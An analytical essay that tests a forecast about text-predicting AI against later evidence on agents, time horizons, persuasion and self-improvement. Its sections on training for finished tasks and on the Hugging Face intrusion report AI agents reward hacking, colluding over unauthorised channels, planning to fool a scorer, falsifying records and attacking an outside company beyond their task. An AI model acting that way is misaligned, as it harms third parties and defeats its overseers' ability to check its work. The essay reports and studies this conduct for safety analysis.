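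The base model's answer may also change if the prompt mentions the newspapers, because people who know about the checks write different plans. So one changed answer does not by itself show that a system pursues goals in the world. A tester should also give the system text by writers with other aims, such as a watchdog that warns donors about misleading appeals. A pure predictor's output should follow the aims of whoever seems to be writing. If a system keeps favouring donations to the library even when continuing these writers' text, the goal probably belongs to the system rather than to a character.

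Stiennon and colleagues' method rewards a model for output that people are predicted to prefer. Companies do not usually reward a chatbot for raising money. But a reader's approval is also a small effect on the world, and training for it can favour a plan that looks good over one that works.

### Where the argument stops applying

The argument from training is a good reason to expect that a base model would have no persistent goals of its own. Barnett's forecast was about a base model, so he was probably right that it would not try to optimise the world. His conclusion that it would not be very dangerous is weaker, because a base model can still write a harmful plan for someone else to carry out.

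The argument depends on how developers train and use the model, and they can change both. If they reward it for completing tasks, its score depends on what its outputs cause, so the first and third premises are false. If they connect it to software that executes its commands, it still chooses only among tokens, but some of them now send an email or delete a file.

Either change can be enough by itself. A base model in such a harness may have no goals of its own, but if it simulates a character with a goal, the harness will carry out the character's plan and feed back the results. The combined system could then pass the test for world-optimisation even though the model alone fails it. A model with no tools could also learn from rewards to choose its words for their effect on the reader. Commercial agents usually have both the rewards and the tools, so finding out whether they pursue goals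 requires experiments on those agents and cannot be settled by how their base models learned to predict text.

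## What happened when language models were given tools and goals

A language model becomes an agent when a program treats its output as commands. The program is the harness, and it works in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model a text that states the task and lists the commands it can use, such as one for searching the web.
2. The model continues the text, and the continuation contains a command.
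3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues the longer text, usually with another command. The loop ends when the model produces a command that means it has finished, or when the budget runs out.

The text the model continues now includes the results of its own earlier output, unlike the fixed text a base model trains on.

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. The harness gave the model a question and the text of a page, and the model produced commands to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. It then wrote an answer that cited the quotations. OpenAI trained it to imitate people doing the same task, and used a reward model like the one for summaries to pick the best of several answers. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those of the people it had imitated.

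In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method that needed no further training. They gave Google's base model PaLM a few worked examples in which a written thought came before some of the commands, and PaLM followed the same pattern on new tasks. In a text game about finding and moving objects in a house, PaLM succeeded in 71% of games in its best trial, compared with 45% when the examples left out the thoughts. The commenter who told Barnett that a user could easily turn a language model into an agent was therefore right, at least about simple agents.

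### Rewarding finished tasks

Agents like these often failed at long tasks because each additional command was another chance to make a mistake. If each command has a 98% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a 50-command task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Developers have since trained models on whole tasks. The model works in its harness until it stops, and then a program checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote. If the outcome passes, training makes the tokens of that run more probable, including any that corrected an earlier mistake. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models.

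This training rewards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developer wanted. The table uses invented figures to compare a sound task with a broken one that nobody can solve honestly. It assumes that the model sometimes cheats, that the check cannot distinguish cheating from honest work, and that training makes any run that passes fifty times as likely as before, relative to runs that fail.

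| Task | Honest pass | Cheating pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, before training | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Sound, after training | 92.7% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Broken, before training | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Broken, after training | 0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Training on the sound task mostly produces honest work. Only cheating earns a reward on the broken task, so a developer who overlooks such tasks trains the model to cheat when honest work fails.

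### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, compares agents by how long their tasks take people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it has over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *t*:

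P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

H is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses the rounded values given in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
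| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

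The longest horizons are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ends. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

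Horizons are much shorter if the agent has to be more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With these figures, the formula gives *s* ≈ 0.58 and predicts 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes or less. The two-minute figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR would need many more short tasks to measure such high success rates.

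Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

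An agent with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 12 hours. METR's professionals were new to each project, so someone who knew the project would have been faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people or agents and seldom penalize mistakes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter, based on OpenAI's and Google's records of their own use of agents. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

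Doubling the time horizon also means a larger increase in difficulty at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Most of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore relatively easy, and the later gains took more improvement than the chart suggests.

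METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially on a task set that included much longer tasks, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

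### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

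OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment and retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting a particular flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat.

Within four hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. But in their written reasoning, they predicted that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many joined after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside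 their assigned task.

By the test in the previous section, a system pursues a goal if it would change its actions when their effects changed. These agents had the answers but kept working because they predicted that the answers alone would fail. Some ended their runs early, at the risk of failing, to gain information for the others. A fixed habit cannot easily explain this behaviour. The model may still have been continuing a story about a team of hackers, with each agent as a character, but the harness carried out the characters' plans, so the result for Hugging Face was the same.

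The agents' goal is less clear. Cotra, one of the investigators, was struck by how often agents helped each other when it did nothing for their own tasks. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives her personal view that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring that, so she was expressing alarm, not reporting a finding of the investigation. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, and used messages and concealment to do it.

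Some of the evidence favours this narrower reading. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained entries that an agent had falsified, but these were small, easily noticed trials. Researchers could help settle the matter by convincing some agents that nobody would check how they got the answer. Agents that cared only about passing should then submit it and stop.

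The incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The 700 attackers were a small percentage of the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others may never have seen the messages. At least one agent that saw them, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report, judged the attack malicious and did not join. Most of the activity came from one internal model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, accounted for roughly 5% of it. The agents' behaviour may therefore depend heavily on how a company trains a model, and the investigators did not cover training.

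There are other reasons to be cautious about the findings. The investigators had so much material that AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra's team does not think this agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

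The intrusion was the most serious of several cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. OpenAI has also described a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July and that the investigators did not examine.

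### Persuasion by text

A system that only writes can still do harm if people act on what it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers released the first results in June and a follow-up in September.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader and rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

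The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and by how much AI beat the humans.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
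|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written in their place. This did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

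The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with persuasiveness. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly failed to notice which claims were false.

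The AI matched some of the world's best debaters when it was limited to human speed and beat them when it wasn't. This shows a weakness in Barnett's claim about danger, because software with only human-level language skill can write far faster than a person and talk to many people at once.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

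Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A short-lived effect could still help a fraudster, who needs to persuade someone only once. But the participants had agreed to take part in paid research, and most people would not give a stranger's arguments 14 minutes of attention.

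The researchers chose what the AI should argue for, so nothing in these results suggests that it had aims of its own.

### Whether AI is improving itself explosively

The commenters on Barnett's post feared something more dramatic than fraud. One argued that a system with human-level skill in programming and mathematics could improve itself, and that each improvement would speed up the next. If the first doubling of its speed takes a year, the second six months, and each later one half as long again, the total time is

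1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years

so its speed would in theory become infinite after two years. The commenter added that this could happen only without a person in the loop, because people would set a limit on the pace.

Barnett doubted that one human-level system would find improvements faster than a team of experts. He thought automated improvement would be much like the ordinary kind, in which people test ideas and keep the ones that work, and he expected no quick transition to superintelligence.

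Whether the doublings speed up depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a product of three numbers:

- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort (about 1);
- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point that a model scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (unknown);
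- the number of points gained for a given proportional improvement in algorithms (about 6.5, so doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points).

Progress accelerates without growth in staff or computing power if the product is greater than 1, which requires each extra point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the unknown number by comparing two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart. When the weaker one came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Even if that is true, the speedup is only 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which makes the product about 0.56.

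So by this estimate there was no self-sustaining acceleration. However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that their newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. Taken literally, a doubling would cross the threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. But METR considered the estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them in informal polls and a company does not speed up as much as its individual engineers.

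Anthropic has published two other measures, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The number of lines of code each engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Neither measures the speed of research as a whole, because more code need not mean more progress and decisions are only part of the work.

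METR provided an outside check in November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

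Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other companies go faster. METR noted that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the speed-up look larger than it is.

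In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez writes that Anthropic has promised stronger security by the time AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it had not reached that point. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra thinks it now has. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, with a range that extends well above and below it.

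Agents working alone are much less impressive than researchers working with agents. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so they would have gained about 4% with the full budget. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

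So far, Barnett's prediction has held up better than the commenter's. There has been no explosion, and people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant. But when Barnett doubted that AI could improve on a team of experts, he overlooked the possibility that the team would use the AI. Using it seems to have made Anthropic considerably faster. The commenter's prediction also remains untested, because it was about systems that improve themselves without people. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

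### Effects on work

Barnett expected such a system to automate some types of job without necessarily changing the structure of the economy radically. Most of the evidence to late 2026 supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

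Studies of individual workers give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI made experienced programmers less productive. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Better models may explain part of the difference, but people may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

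Cunningham and colleagues note that AI's measured contribution to total economic output is still small relative to its measured capabilities. Output figures may miss part of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) used online experiments to measure how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users is substantially greater than the AI companies' revenues.

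These studies mostly cover years when agents were much weaker than they are now, and firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. They support Barnett's expectation for the first seven of his twenty years but are a poor guide to the other thirteen.

### Danger with and without tools

Barnett's claim of low danger holds in a limited sense for a system that only writes text. Such a system cannot break into a company by itself, and the persuasion experiments give no reason to think it would choose its own targets. It can still help a person deceive others, and do so faster than any human helper. The harm depends on how many people it reaches and whether they act before the persuasive effect fades.

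The claim fails for agents, because Barnett's reason for it no longer applies. The agents at OpenAI chose actions for their predicted effects, adjusted their plans and attacked a real company. No one had told them to attack it, and they seem to have done so mostly to get a passing score. The attack therefore doesn't show that agents are likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does show that a modest goal can lead to a serious crime.

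A text-only system can be turned into an agent. With PaLM, a short program and a few worked examples were enough to make a simple one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can control which tools the model gets, but once the company publishes the parameters, anyone with enough hardware can connect the model to whatever they like.
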